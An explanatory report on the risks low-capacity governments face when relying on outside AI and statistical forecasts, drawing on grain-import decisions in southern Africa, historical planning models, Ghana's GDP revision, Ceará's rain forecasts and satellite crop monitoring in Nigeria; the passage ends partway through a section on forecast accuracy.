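# AI forecasting in low-capacity public agencies and the risk of unaccountable dependence

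## Forecasts in public planning and the meaning of thin analytic capacity

Governments plan with forecasts. A food ministry estimates the coming harvest before it decides on imports, a finance ministry bases its budget on expected revenue, and a health ministry forecasts disease and the medicines needed to treat it. In many low- and middle-income countries, organisations outside the government now produce some of these estimates, often with artificial intelligence (AI) models that learn statistical patterns from past records and apply them to current ones. A low-capacity agency is a public body with too few analysts, records or funds to build, test or replace the forecasts it uses. Such an agency can gain a great deal from an outside forecast because it could not have produced one as good itself, but for the same reason it may be unable to notice when the forecast is wrong.

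### From data to decision

Zimbabwe's cabinet made a typical planning decision in September 2026. The previous harvest had been good on official figures, and a 2025 regulation required millers to buy at least 40 per cent of their grain locally. The government then began to expect a drought linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to dry out southern Africa. According to The Zimbabwean's *Zimbabwe set to resume grain imports amid looming drought* (2026), it expected cereal output to fall from 2.74 million tonnes to 1.6 million, and before farmers had planted that crop, the cabinet agreed to let private firms import grain for food and animal feed.

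Several steps connect the weather to that decision. A model uses data such as rainfall readings, satellite images and past harvests to produce a forecast. Zimbabwe's Meteorological Services Department forecast less rain and higher temperatures than usual, and somebody then had to estimate what a dry season would mean in tonnes of grain. Neither press account of the decision mentions AI, but the steps are the same whether that estimate is made with a spreadsheet or a neural network. The government acts when the estimate reaches a threshold, in this case by permitting imports.

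Errors can arise when a forecast passes from one stage to the next, as well as within each stage. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Relaxes Grain Import Regulations Amid Drought Fears, Lower Harvest Forecast* (2026) reported that output would fall *by* about 1.6 million tonnes from 2.68 million, which would leave only 1.08 million, rather than *to* about 1.6 million. The difference is half a million tonnes, at least a third of what Zimbabwe imported in the 2024 drought.

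Malawi's government acted on the El Niño forecast but had trouble buying the maize. In July 2026 it gave its National Food Reserve Agency 100 billion kwacha to buy maize before El Niño arrived (allAfrica, *Malawi Unveils K100 Billion Maize Reserve Plan*, 2026). By September the agency was struggling to get grain from the 185 suppliers it had engaged to deliver 108,000 tonnes, and it had begun buying from anyone with a tonne to sell (Singini, *NFRA opens maize market after procurement shortfall*, 2026).

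### When to act on a forecast

Kenya's agriculture secretary projected a maize deficit of 5.4 million bags in August 2026, and the government decided to import one million, according to Capital FM's *Kenya* (2026). A harvest forecast alone can't show whether that was too little, because it doesn't include the cost of imports or the losses from a shortage. The standard way to account for both is the cost-loss rule, which *Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) traces to a 1977 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy.

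Suppose a ministry can import reserve grain early for $2 million, which would save it $10 million in emergency purchases and relief if drought comes. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss avoided and *p* the probability of drought. Acting costs C whether or not drought comes. Waiting costs L if drought comes and nothing otherwise, so it costs *p* × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when *p* exceeds C/L, which here is 0.2. If the probability of drought is 0.3, waiting costs $3 million on average and the ministry should import. If it is 0.1, waiting costs $1 million on average and the ministry should hold off.

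A ministry that follows the rule will often look foolish, because at a drought probability of 0.3 it will have paid for grain it did not need seven times in ten. It still saves money, since ten such seasons cost $20 million with early imports and about $30 million without them.

The simple version leaves out some costs. Imported grain that arrives after a good harvest can lower the price farmers get. If that damage comes to $1 million, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 3/11, or about 0.27. The valuation method in *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* includes such costs of acting in vain, and it requires decision-makers to confirm that a threshold holds up under every plausible estimate of costs and losses. That confirmation is difficult because L is usually a guess. If officials can only place L between $5 million and $20 million, the threshold in the simple version could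 be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.1, and a forecast of 0.25 would support either decision.

Both Zimbabwean press accounts give a tonnage but no probability. The ministry cannot apply the rule to a single figure of 1.6 million tonnes. It would need the probability that the harvest will be too small for private trade to cover the shortfall.

### The terms of forecasting

The rule also assumes that the stated probability is right, a condition that *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states explicitly for decisions about icy roads. This property is called calibration: of all the seasons to which a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of drought, about 30 per cent should turn out dry. If only one in ten does, the ministry in the example pays $2 million each time to avert an average loss of $1 million, so it loses money by following the rule.

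In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers weekly forecasts of when the monsoon rains would begin in their area. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) built the system from two AI weather models and a statistical one, as they describe in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. One of the AI models was overconfident on its own, meaning that events it rated as highly probable happened less often than it forecast. Blending it with the statistical model corrected its calibration.

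A baseline is a simple forecast, such as the historical average, that a model must beat to be worth using. A model may beat the historical average and still be less accurate than a farmer's own estimate. For one region, the average of past years gave a 9 per cent chance that the rains would start in the week after 26 June. The figure rose to 42 per cent when Aitken and colleagues included the fact that the rains had not started yet, which any farmer could have noticed.

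Lead time is the time between issuing a forecast and the event it concerns. The Indian system performed best one week ahead and kept some advantage over the baseline up to four weeks ahead. That is useful for planting, but a ministry importing grain by sea needs months of notice, and forecast skill generally falls as lead time grows.

A hindcast is a forecast for a past date that uses only what was known at the time. It lets researchers test a model on decades of weather without waiting decades. Aitken and colleagues approximated this for 2000–2024 by forecasting each year with a model fitted to all the other years, including later ones. They also held out 1965–1978 as a separate test.

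Ground truth is the measured outcome used to score a forecast. For the monsoon, it came from the rain gauges of India's weather service. Harvests are harder to measure. In August 2026, millers in southern Zimbabwe reported that a shortage of local maize had caused 24 of them to stop milling, while the government insisted that the country had grain. Delta, a large buyer of cereals, put the previous year's harvest below the official figure. If the official figure was too high, a model that matched it would have overestimated the harvest by the same amount.

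A ministry cannot tell from a supplier's general accuracy figures which forecast suits a particular decision. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared a machine-learning weather model with a conventional one based on physical equations, using simulated decisions about frost, heat and wind power. The ranking of the two models changed from one decision to another, even between similar ones. An import decision may therefore need a different model from a planting decision.

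### What thin capacity looks like

Analytic capacity consists of the people, records and money an agency needs to make a forecast or to judge somebody else's. Weather stations are the easiest part to count. The Systematic Observations Financing Facility is a UN fund that pays for them in poorer countries. According to the fund's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026), only 9 per cent of the surface stations required in least developed countries and small island states report to international standards. For upper-air stations, which take readings high in the atmosphere, the share is 13 per cent. Across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, seven surface stations report to those standards. Rwanda recently went from one compliant station to four.

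When assessors surveyed Chad's weather network in May 2024, it had one compliant surface station out of the 33 required and no working upper-air capacity. SOFF's *Chad Investment Funding Request* (2025) lists 15 stations that needed only new batteries. But the national weather agency's budget covers mainly salaries. Apart from a royalty from the aviation industry, it has no money for running or maintaining equipment, so it had no obvious way to replace the batteries when they next ran out.

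Staff are harder to count and replace. An undated World Meteorological Organization (WMO) profile of Malawi's weather service records nine meteorologists due to retire within five years. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which is helping the service build up its observing network, lists needs in calibrating instruments, analysing data and maintaining equipment. In SOFF's capacity-building work across all its countries, staff recruitment was delayed the most.

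Statistical offices, which supply much of the ground truth for forecasts other than weather forecasts, have lost funding at the same time. A UN task force surveyed them between May and September 2025 for *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025). Of the 65 offices that gave relevant answers, 45 had suffered funding cuts since January, including all 11 in low-income countries and 19 of the 22 in sub-Saharan Africa. The cuts affected 181 surveys, of which about one in six were cancelled and three in ten delayed. About 40 per cent of the offices with cuts reported harm to their agricultural censuses. Only about half of the offices approached replied, so these shares are a rough indication. Rich countries are affected too. The US farm statistics service has lost nearly 40 per cent of its staff since 2024, according to the Data Rescue Project's *New Report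 Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies*.

After a survey is cancelled, a ministry can still receive forecasts every season, and may not miss the survey until someone wants to check whether those forecasts were accurate.

### Who supplies the forecasts

A supplier is whoever makes or runs the forecast, which may be a company, a university, an international body or a donor-funded programme. allAfrica's *Malawi's Maize Harvest Expected to Rebound* (2026) reports that one such programme, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), forecasts an average 2026 maize crop in Malawi, still short of national need. In Chad, the UN's World Food Programme is developing the forecast levels that will trigger early action on drought and flood, and intends to hand the system to the government "eventually".

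Among these suppliers, companies answer to their customers and owners, donor programmes to the governments that fund them, university teams to their grant-makers, and international bodies to their member states. An agency that pays for a forecast can write its demands into the contract, but one that receives a forecast free often has no contract, which makes it harder to complain.

A single forecast often depends on several suppliers. The Indian monsoon forecasts combined a Google model with one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body. A team led from the University of Chicago blended the two using rain-gauge data from India's own weather service, and the ministry sent out the result. If the forecast had failed, finding the fault would have meant checking each supplier's contribution.

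### Ordinary and unaccountable dependence

None of this makes dependence a fault in itself. Every weather service depends on others, because a forecast more than a few days ahead needs observations from around the world. Rich countries also depend on poorer ones. Experiments at the European centre found that extra stations in data-scarce regions could cut forecast errors in Africa by more than 30 per cent, and the missing readings affect forecasts elsewhere too. Malawi's weather service works with Norway's on AI forecasting, and its own forecasters play a central part in testing the AI forecasts alongside conventional ones, as the WMO's *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* describes. This is ordinary dependence because, although the partner is foreign and the method is new, people in Malawi are comparing the output with Malawian weather.

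Unaccountable dependence is reliance on a forecast that the agency cannot check, contest or replace, and whose errors nobody has to answer for.

- *Check.* Can the agency compare past forecasts with what happened, and with a baseline? It needs a record of the forecasts as issued, some ground truth, and a member of staff with the time and training to score one against the other.
- *Contest.* Can officials find out how the supplier reached a figure, and make it reconsider when local evidence points the other way?
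- *Replace.* If the forecast stopped or got worse, could the agency switch to another supplier, run a model itself, or fall back on a baseline it can compute?
- *Answer.* Is some named person or body obliged to explain an error, and to correct it or pay for it?

*From promise to practice*, by the IGC, an economic research centre that works with Zambia's finance ministry, similarly recommends that high-stakes government AI be transparent, auditable and contestable. It also advises governments to make vendors prove that their models work on local cases.

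Agencies rarely pass or fail all four at once. The Indian programme does well on checking, since the team publicly archived its 2025 forecasts as it made them and the state owns the rain gauges. Chad does badly on checking, with one compliant station, and could not easily replace the trigger system that outsiders are building. It has some room to contest, because government representatives sit in the working group on early action. A large budget does not guarantee a pass. South Africa's statistics office has almost 3 billion rand, but an official there told ITWeb, speaking of AI and big data, "You don't have control over the data source."

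One can object that the tests miss what matters most, whether the forecast is good. An agency is better off using an accurate forecast it cannot check than carefully checking a poor one. For instance, MacLeod and colleagues simulated a drought-like hazard that strikes one year in five, with the same ratio of cost to loss as the grain example. Their forecast caught 80 per cent of the events, and 40 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. At those rates, even a ministry that did not understand the model at all would have an average yearly bill of about $0.93 million, against $2 million if it imported every year or never did.

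The ministry would not know it was in this fortunate position, however. In the same simulation, users needed around 20 forecasts to be 95 per cent confident that they had saved money compared with never acting, which means about 20 years for a seasonal forecast issued once a year. With a weaker forecast, like the one available for Kenya's long rains, the wait was at least 50 years. Officials therefore cannot tell from experience alone, within their careers, whether a seasonal forecast is good or bad. The agency has to rely on hindcasts instead, and if it cannot run or examine them itself, it has to take the supplier's word.

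## Imported planning models and statistical systems before AI

Governments short of analysts relied on imported planning methods for decades before AI forecasting. New states brought in foreign economists to write their development plans. Lenders calculated how much aid each economy needed, and statistical offices measured national income by rules published by the United Nations. Historians and economists have since traced who built these systems, what local staff could change and what became of the systems.

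### A development plan for Nigeria

Wolfgang Stolper, a Vienna-born American economist, arrived in Lagos in July 1960, a few months before Nigeria became independent, to write the country's five-year economic plan. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, paid for the planning unit he headed, but he was a Nigerian civil servant and answered to a Nigerian minister. Several Nigerians and two other Americans worked with him in the unit. *On a mission* (Morgan, 2025) reconstructs the work largely from the diary Stolper sent home to his wife.

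Stolper had little data to plan with. The most recent survey of the economy stopped at about 1958. In August 1960 he expected new estimates of national income within two weeks, and in March 1961 he was still waiting for them. Statisticians in the Western region, which had the best data of Nigeria's three regions, thought that many of their farm figures could be wrong by 15 per cent in either direction, and some by 50 per cent. Stolper later called his book about the experience *Planning without Facts* (1966).

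He began by asking the federal and regional governments which projects they wanted, and estimated the costs and benefits of each one. He judged a scheme of farm settlements too expensive, for example, because it would have trained so few young farmers. He then checked the remaining projects against the national accounts, a set of tables showing everything the economy produces, earns and spends, in which the totals must match. This exposed plans the country could not sustain. A donor might pay for a hospital, but Nigeria would still have to find the doctors and pay them every year.

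Stolper's check for matching totals could catch an inconsistent plan, but it was of little use against bad data. If statisticians overestimate the harvest, they overestimate farmers' income by the same amount, and the tables still balance.

Nigerians could change much of what went into the plan, since their governments proposed the projects and supplied most of the figures. But the calculation depended heavily on Stolper, who wrote in his diary that even his junior American colleagues did not quite understand how he used detail. In 1962, after the federal parliament had passed the plan, the prime minister's Indian economic adviser, Narayan Prasad, changed a key figure while Stolper was away. The accounts no longer balanced, and Stolper had to recalculate the main totals before the government could send the plan to aid donors. This account of a quarrel between two foreign advisers comes from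 Stolper's diary, so Prasad's reasons are missing. According to Morgan (2008), in *"On a Mission" with Mutable Mobiles*, a Nigerian newspaper had already pointed to Prasad's tax-free salary of £5,000 in 1961 and called for Nigerian economists to play a bigger part.

The final plan covered six years and £677 million of spending, half of it from foreign aid. In the first year donors gave less than expected, the prices of Nigeria's main farm exports fell sharply, and ministries spent less than planned. Stolper had already left. Only a handful of Nigerian administrators remained to carry out the plan, according to UMass Amherst's *Historical Context*, and a coup in 1966 and the civil war that followed halted it. The economist W. Arthur Lewis criticized the plan for incomplete feasibility studies and too little public participation, according to Country Studies' *The Role of Government*. The second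 criticism is hard to reconcile with Morgan's account of Stolper touring farms, fisheries and regional offices to ask people what they wanted.

No plan would have survived the war, so the plan's collapse is weak evidence about the method. The planning unit came under Nigerian leadership when Oje Aboyade, an economist who had criticised the plan, succeeded Stolper as its head. A Nigerian professor drafted the second and third national plans, according to TheCable's *Our new national development plan*.

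### The financing gap

Stolper's plan counted on aid for half of its money. Lenders had a formula for working out how much aid a country needed, known as the financing-gap model. It begins with a target for growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The analyst multiplies the target by the capital-output ratio, which is the amount of investment assumed to raise yearly output by one unit:

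investment needed = capital-output ratio × target growth

financing gap = investment needed − domestic saving

If the ratio is 4 and the target is 6 per cent, the country needs to invest 24 per cent of GDP. If it saves 15 per cent, foreign money has to fill a gap of 9 per cent of GDP, or $900 million a year for an economy of $10 billion.

The result depends heavily on the ratio, for which analysts commonly used values between 2 and 5. With the same target and the same saving, the gap changes as follows:

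| Capital-output ratio | Investment needed (% of GDP) | Gap (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | none |
| 3 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 |

Economists did not design the Harrod-Domar formula for poor countries. Its two origins were Evsey Domar's 1946 article on investment and recessions in the United States and the work of the British economist Roy Harrod. Boianovsky, a historian of economics, found no textual evidence that either man endorsed this use of their ideas. Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout turned the formula into a model of aid needs in 1966. Economists at the World Bank computerised the model in 1971, when Chenery was chief economic adviser to the Bank's president.

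By the 1990s, more than 90 per cent of the World Bank's country economists were using some version of the financing gap model, according to *The Ghost of Financing Gap* (Easterly, 1999). They chose the ratio of investment to growth and the saving assumption, then presented the resulting gap at the meetings where donors agreed how much aid to give, though donors also applied their own judgement. For Uganda in 1996, they assumed a ratio of 3 and growth of 7 per cent, which implies investment of 21 per cent of GDP. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) taught officials from developing countries to do the same calculation. An official with that training could repeat it and argue for another ratio, but the Bank's staff chose the figures that donors saw.

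Easterly was a World Bank economist who had helped extend the model. As far as he knew, nobody had tested it fully on data from many countries, so he checked both of its links.

The first link is from aid to investment. If aid fills a gap in investment, an extra dollar of aid should produce at least an extra dollar of investment. Easterly estimated how investment moved with aid in each of 88 countries between 1965 and 1995, measuring both as shares of GDP. Only six countries showed a statistically significant rise in investment of at least one dollar per dollar of aid, and two of those, Hong Kong and China, had received almost no aid. In 36 countries, investment was significantly lower when aid was higher.

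To test the second link, from investment to growth, he compared growth with the previous year's investment in 138 countries, using data from 1950 to 1992. A country passed if the relationship was positive and significant, went through zero as the formula requires, and implied a ratio between 2 and 5. Israel, Liberia, Réunion and Tunisia passed. Tunisia was therefore the only country that fitted the whole model, and one success among so many countries could easily be due to chance.

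Easterly also calculated the growth the model predicted for each country from the aid it actually received. By this calculation, Zambia would have become an industrialised country, but it was one of the poorest in the world. Across all the aid recipients, the correlation between predicted and actual growth was slightly negative. Predicting the same average growth rate for every country would therefore have produced a smaller mean squared error, the usual measure of forecast error.

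A negative relationship between aid and investment in some countries does not prove that aid discourages investment, because a drought can reduce investment and bring in aid at the same time. Easterly accepted this and claimed only that aid and investment had not moved together as the model's users expected. That is still a serious failing in a tool for predicting what aid will do. He also limited the test to the short run, because other research had found a robust long-run relationship between investment and growth.

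Defenders of the model replied that investment was necessary for growth, though not sufficient. Easterly tested that claim too. If each percentage point of growth requires investment of 3.5 per cent of GDP, growth of 7 per cent should require 24.5 per cent. Only 9 per cent of the years in which countries grew by at least 7 per cent followed a year with that much investment.

The model also gave governments an incentive to save less. In the example above, a country that let its saving fall from 15 to 12 per cent of GDP would see its gap widen from 9 to 12 per cent and could ask for more aid.

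Even so, the model was still in use when Easterly published his test, and he expected it to remain so. Aid agencies could use it to justify their lending with a quick calculation. Analysts who used it could point out that everyone else did, and anyone who built a better model would do all the work while the whole profession benefited. Academic economists had little to gain from testing a model they had abandoned.

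### National accounts on thin data

Every figure in the financing-gap calculation is a share of GDP, which a statistical office has to measure first. The rules for measuring GDP come from the UN's System of National Accounts, which has 1968, 1993 and 2008 editions. Colonial and British bodies commissioned Nigeria's first accounts, for 1950/51, from two Cambridge researchers, Alan Prest and Ian Stewart. They worked with Godfrey Lardner, a Nigerian civil servant who had become the most senior official in the planning ministry by the end of Stolper's stay.

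Measuring a whole economy in detail is expensive, so statisticians do it for one base year and estimate later years by applying growth rates to the base-year figures. Suppose that in the base year an economy produces 100 units, all from farms and shops. Years later those farms and shops produce 150, and new kinds of business that did not exist in the base year produce another 90. An office that only updates its figures for farms and shops will report 150 instead of 240. When it counts the new businesses, its reported GDP will jump by 60 per cent.

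Ghana's old GDP series used a base year of 1993 and the 1968 edition of the UN national accounting rules (Tribe and Huq 2019, *Ghana's new national income data series*). In November 2010 the country's statistical service replaced it with a series based on 2006 and the 1993 rules, which raised measured GDP by 60 per cent. Jerven (2013) writes in *Poor Numbers* that the new figures included additional activities worth about $13 billion and moved Ghana from the low-income to the lower-middle-income group of countries. In *The Dismal State of Numbers for Economic Governance in Africa*, Jerven writes that GDP "almost doubled", which overstates the increase. The old series had missed 37.5 per cent of the economy as measured by the new one.

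That is still a large error for anyone planning with the figures. Debt equal to 50 per cent of the old GDP would have been only 31 per cent of the new one, and tax revenue equal to 16 per cent of the old GDP would have been 10 per cent of the new one. Officials might have been too cautious about borrowing and too satisfied with their tax collection, even if their arithmetic was correct. Nigeria announced an even larger revision in April 2014, when it moved its base year from 1990 to 2010 and overtook South Africa as Africa's largest economy.

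Under the UN rules, Ghana's statisticians could choose new sources and a new base year, and the IMF recommended changing the base year every five years. Yet the median base year in the region was 2000, more than a decade old, according to *The problem with African development statistics* in *Significance*. Staffing was part of the problem. *How much should we trust developing country GDP* includes a passage from Jerven's book in which he returns to Zambia in 2010 and finds one man preparing the national accounts. An office that small can fill in the standard tables each year but has nobody to spare for rebuilding them.

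Comparability between countries, the usual defence of an imported standard, depends on their applying it to similar data. In *Comparability of GDP estimates in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2013), Jerven argues that uneven methods and poor data make GDP rankings of the region's countries misleading. Even comparing Ghana with its own past was difficult. When Jerven spoke to the Africa Research Institute, Ghana's statisticians had not yet joined the old and new series, and the UN's statistical office was unsure how to. Without a joined series, nobody could tell how much of the jump in GDP came from growth since 1993 and how much from changes in definitions.

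However, Ghana's own statistical office made the correction. It had published rules and could apply a later edition of them to better data. Jerven and Ebo Duncan, who examined the causes of the revision, thought that the many other countries with old base years and under-used data could learn from it. A country subject to the financing-gap model had no comparable way to repair it.

The outcome depends on whether governments pay for such offices. In *Why we need to invest in African development statistics*, Jerven (2013) told a committee overseeing Africa's adoption of the 2008 rules that the growing demand for economic data would be met, but that it was unclear who would supply the data.

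### Rain forecasts and seed in Ceará

Ceará, a semi-arid state in north-east Brazil, had far more control over its forecasts because its own meteorological agency, Funceme, issued them. Funceme began in the early 1970s to support cloud seeding, in which aircraft release particles into clouds to encourage rain. In the early 1990s it started giving state officials regular forecasts of the rainy season. *The social and policy implications of seasonal forecasting*, by Lemos, Nelson and colleagues, examines how the state used these forecasts, drawing on interviews with officials and a 1998 survey of 484 rural families.

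The scientific inputs came from research institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Brazil. Meteorologists from Funceme and neighbouring states met once a year, before the rains, to review them. They marked each signal, such as sea temperatures in the Pacific, as favourable, neutral or unfavourable, and combined the marks into probabilities for five categories of rainfall. Critics said this method relied too much on personal judgement, but it meant that local staff understood the forecast and could change it.

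Under a programme called Hora de Plantar ("time to plant"), the state offered farmers improved seed, but released it in each municipality only when conditions seemed right for planting. From 1992 a Funceme computer model estimated soil moisture from daily rainfall, and the agriculture department released seed where the soil could sustain plants through at least 11 days without rain. The model relied on a single rain gauge in each municipal centre, in a region where one village can have rain while the next stays dry. The Bank of Brazil also used Funceme's forecasts in its decisions on farm loans, and lent less to small farmers when they predicted poor rains.

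The arrangement's early success was less impressive than it first appeared. According to the published account, advance warning helped the state harvest 80 per cent of its average grain crop in the 1992 drought, compared with 15 per cent in the 1987 drought, when it had no forecast. When Lemos and colleagues checked the official production figures, they found 61 per cent for 1992 and 36 per cent for 1987. Even this smaller difference may owe little to the forecast, because rainfall totals also differed between the two years and the timing of rain matters as much as the total.

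In 1993 Funceme predicted that the drought would end, but Ceará had one of its driest seasons on record, and the agency's president left soon afterwards. In 1997 Funceme forecast below-average, unevenly spread rain. Rain fell in many places in January, but Funceme treated it as a pre-season anomaly. The government had promised to distribute all the seed by 18 January, but it began in late February, and some municipalities got theirs only in April, after the planting season had essentially ended. The rains stopped in mid-season, so the forecast was right, but the public had already decided that it was wrong.

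Many farmers had planted their own seed. In the survey, 54 per cent of families had used the state's seed at some time, and 43 per cent complained that it came late. One farmer said that planting and losing was better than not planting, because "at least I have a chance". The cost-loss rule supports this view: if planting costs a farmer the equivalent of one sack of maize and a good season returns ten, planting is worthwhile whenever the chance of sufficient rain is above one in ten. The state had a reason to be stricter, because farmers who planted with the first rains often had to plant again. But it applied one threshold to a whole municipality, and the families who would go hungry had no say in it.

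Neither office fully accepted the blame. When seed was late, the agriculture department could say that Funceme "had not declared winter yet", although releasing seed was the department's decision. Funceme's seasonal forecast was not an input to the soil model, but its staff said that a dry forecast could affect the number of days they required. Farmers, who could not have been expected to know this, heard the forecast on the radio, saw that there was no seed, and concluded that the forecast was the reason.

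Lemos and colleagues found a better result in emergency drought relief. Officials used Funceme's data to assess need in each municipality, and local committees that included churches and rural unions helped choose which families got work and supplies. Before this, local politicians had handed out relief jobs to supporters. The information still came from Funceme, but the people affected were represented in the decisions.

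The state eventually stopped tying the supply of seed and credit to the forecast, and left planting decisions to farmers. Funceme began to train agricultural advisers to interpret its forecasts and sent its scientists to rural areas. The agency survived, but its reputation did not fully recover. CASTAC's *Making Forecasts Work* describes officials and families still waiting for the forecast every January, and many people still saying it is wrong.

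### Debt records in local hands

Public debt offices offer a stronger case for imported systems. A government that borrows from dozens of lenders needs to know what it owes, to whom and when each payment is due. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, created its Debt Management and Financial Analysis System (DMFAS) more than 40 years ago. According to UNEG, the UN's network of evaluators, the aim was to help low-income countries get better terms from the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments. Without reliable records of their own, countries would have had to accept their creditors' figures in those negotiations.

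UNCTAD's *Debt management and financial analysis system programme* reports that 85 institutions in 63 countries used the software in 2025, and that more than half of the world's least developed countries relied on it. Of the countries using it, 95 per cent kept comprehensive records of central government's external debt in the system, and 91 per cent reported to the World Bank's debt database. The argument from comparability is much stronger for debt than for GDP. Donors also sought comparability in household surveys, through the Demographic and Health Surveys, and in hunger forecasts, through FEWS NET.

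The software came from outside, but national officials enter the loans, produce the reports and make the payments. They can also check the results against signed loan contracts, and a creditor who receives too little will soon complain. A wrong debt record therefore tends to come to light at the next payment, whereas Ghana's official GDP figure was too low for years before the statistical service corrected it. The figures on debt records come from UNCTAD, which has an interest in presenting them well, and a comprehensive record can still contain mistakes. Even so, debt records are easier to check than growth projections or rainfall forecasts.

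Skills have been harder to keep, and an office that has run its own records for decades can still need outside help whenever its trained staff leave. In 2025 the system's users and donors still stressed the need for training because of staff turnover, according to UNCTAD's *Conclusions of the DMFAS Advisory Group* (2025).

The owner of the software also controls whether it is updated and licensed. The Commonwealth Secretariat released a rival system, CS-DRMS, in 1985, and Nigeria used it from the 1990s, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria adopts new software by Commonwealth Secretariat for debt management* (2024). The Secretariat launched a replacement, Meridian, in 2019, and later stopped updating CS-DRMS and extending its licence. Sri Lanka, which depended on CS-DRMS, had to find a replacement, according to Daily Mirror's *Government to purchase Commonwealth Meridian software to maintain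 public debt records*.

Sri Lanka's government reviewed several options and chose Meridian in October 2024, partly because it was compatible with existing systems and came with Commonwealth membership, according to Daily FT's *Govt. to deploy Commonwealth Meridian public debt management system*. Commonwealth Secretariat's *Introducing Commonwealth Meridian* lists the requirements for moving to the system. A country has to sign a new licence and bring its old data up to the required quality, and it may have to buy new hardware. A debt office that has kept careful records can make the move and keep its history, because the loans and the contracts belong to the government.

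## Crop and hunger forecasts in food ministries

Unlike a debt office, which can check its records against signed contracts, a food ministry has to estimate how much grain is in the country's fields. Traditionally, staff interview farmers and cut and weigh the crop from small sample plots (crop cutting), which takes people and vehicles that low-capacity agencies often lack. In 2026 several governments announced that they would use satellite images and AI for part of this work. Researchers have also built models that forecast hunger several months ahead.

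### From satellite image to harvest estimate

A country's production of a crop is the planted area multiplied by the yield, the weight harvested per hectare. To estimate both from satellite images, a supplier has to find the fields, identify the crop in each one, track its growth and convert that growth into tonnes.

Developers train a model to find the fields using images in which people have already traced the boundaries. *A region-wide, multi-year set of crop field boundary labels for Africa* (2024) describes one such training set, with more than 32,000 images of African cropland from 2017 to 2023. Each pixel covers 4.8 metres, so people can make out many smallholders' fields. Separating those fields most accurately takes pixels under 2 metres, and no free source provides such images often enough to follow the seasons. According to *Fields of the Planet* (2026), governments verify subsidies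 and calculate yields field by field, so a map that overlaps closely with the true cropland can still be unusable if it merges neighbouring fields.

The next step is to identify the crop, using differences in planting dates and in how crops reflect light and radar. Radar passes through cloud, which often covers West African fields in the main growing season. Ground Truth Analytics, the company supplying Nigeria's new system, has a library of more than 2 million data points on crop types and growth stages. Its chief executive credits free radar images with improving its models' accuracy by about five per cent, according to Digital Earth Africa's *Mapping the future of African agriculture*.

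Small fields make crop mapping by satellite much harder. In the Indian state of Telangana the average field covers 0.16 hectares, and *Satellite-based Rabi rice paddy field mapping in India* (2025) reports that classification became less accurate as fields got smaller, mostly because the map missed small rice fields. A square field of that size is 40 metres across. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, so 16 pixels cover the field if the grid lines up with its edges. If the grid is half a pixel off in both directions, only 9 pixels fall wholly inside the field, and another 16 mix its crop with neighbouring land.

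The growth stage comes from a series of images over the season. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, and a common index of greenness compares the two:

greenness = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A full canopy that reflects 45 per cent of near-infrared light and 5 per cent of red light has a normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI) of 0.8. Bare soil that reflects 25 per cent of near-infrared light and 20 per cent of red light has an NDVI of about 0.11. The index rises as leaves grow, peaks, and then falls as the crop ripens, so changes in a field's NDVI over the season indicate its growth stage.

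Developers turn the curve into a yield by fitting a model to past seasons for which they have both images and measured harvests. If nobody has measured yields for the same crops in the same region, developers have to use a relationship fitted elsewhere. Errors in area and yield also compound, so a model that overestimates both by 10 per cent overestimates the harvest by 21 per cent.

### Nigeria's agreement with OCP

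On 17 July 2026 Nigeria signed a memorandum of understanding for a National Agro-Productivity System. Its partners are Ground Truth Analytics and OCP Africa, which is part of Morocco's phosphate group. According to *Nigeria, Morocco agree deal on agricultural intelligence food security* (Agbakwuru, 2026), the Presidential Food Systems Coordinating Unit, which the vice president chairs, will coordinate the system, and federal, state and local governments will receive its data. The rollout begins in 15 states (Agbakwuru, 2026; Nda-Isaiah, 2026, *FG Seals AI Crop Monitoring Deal With Morocco, Targets 15 States*).

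Marion Moon, the unit's executive secretary, said the system should solve a problem with farmers' declarations of what they intend to plant, which the government uses to decide on reserves and trade. If the government believes farmers are giving up rice, it opens its reserves, and if they then plant it anyway, the country ends up with a surplus. *Nigeria, Morocco sign satellite-AI monitoring crop deal; rollout begins in 15 states* (Taiwo-Obalonye, 2026) quotes Moon as saying that the federal government needs "real-time visibility" to make trade decisions that fit what the states produce.

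At the signing, the head of Ground Truth Analytics, Driss Kitane, showed a map on which AI had drawn every parcel. As paraphrased in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), he said the images refresh every five days and the technology identifies crops and follows their growth "without human intervention". OCP Africa's chief executive added that the platform effectively replaces extensive field inspections.

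Nigeria has recent field data of its own. Before the agreement, the coordinating unit piloted its planning framework in 13 states, where it surveyed more than 50,000 producers in over 2,000 communities about five major commodities. Ibrahim Hadejia, who signed for the government, said he wanted a system "understood and managed by our institutions". A memorandum of understanding normally records intentions rather than enforceable duties, so any requirement to train Nigerian staff or publish error rates would need to go into a later contract.

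### What 90 to 95 per cent accuracy means

Kitane also said that the same technology predicts Morocco's national wheat harvest up to three months ahead with 90 to 95 per cent accuracy. This probably means that its forecast misses the final figure by 5 to 10 per cent. If so, the forecast is useful, because the previous year's harvest would be a poor guide to the next. Morocco's wheat crop depends mostly on rain and fluctuates with it, according to *Potential for early forecast of Moroccan wheat yields based on climatic drivers*, by Lehmann, Kretschmer and colleagues.

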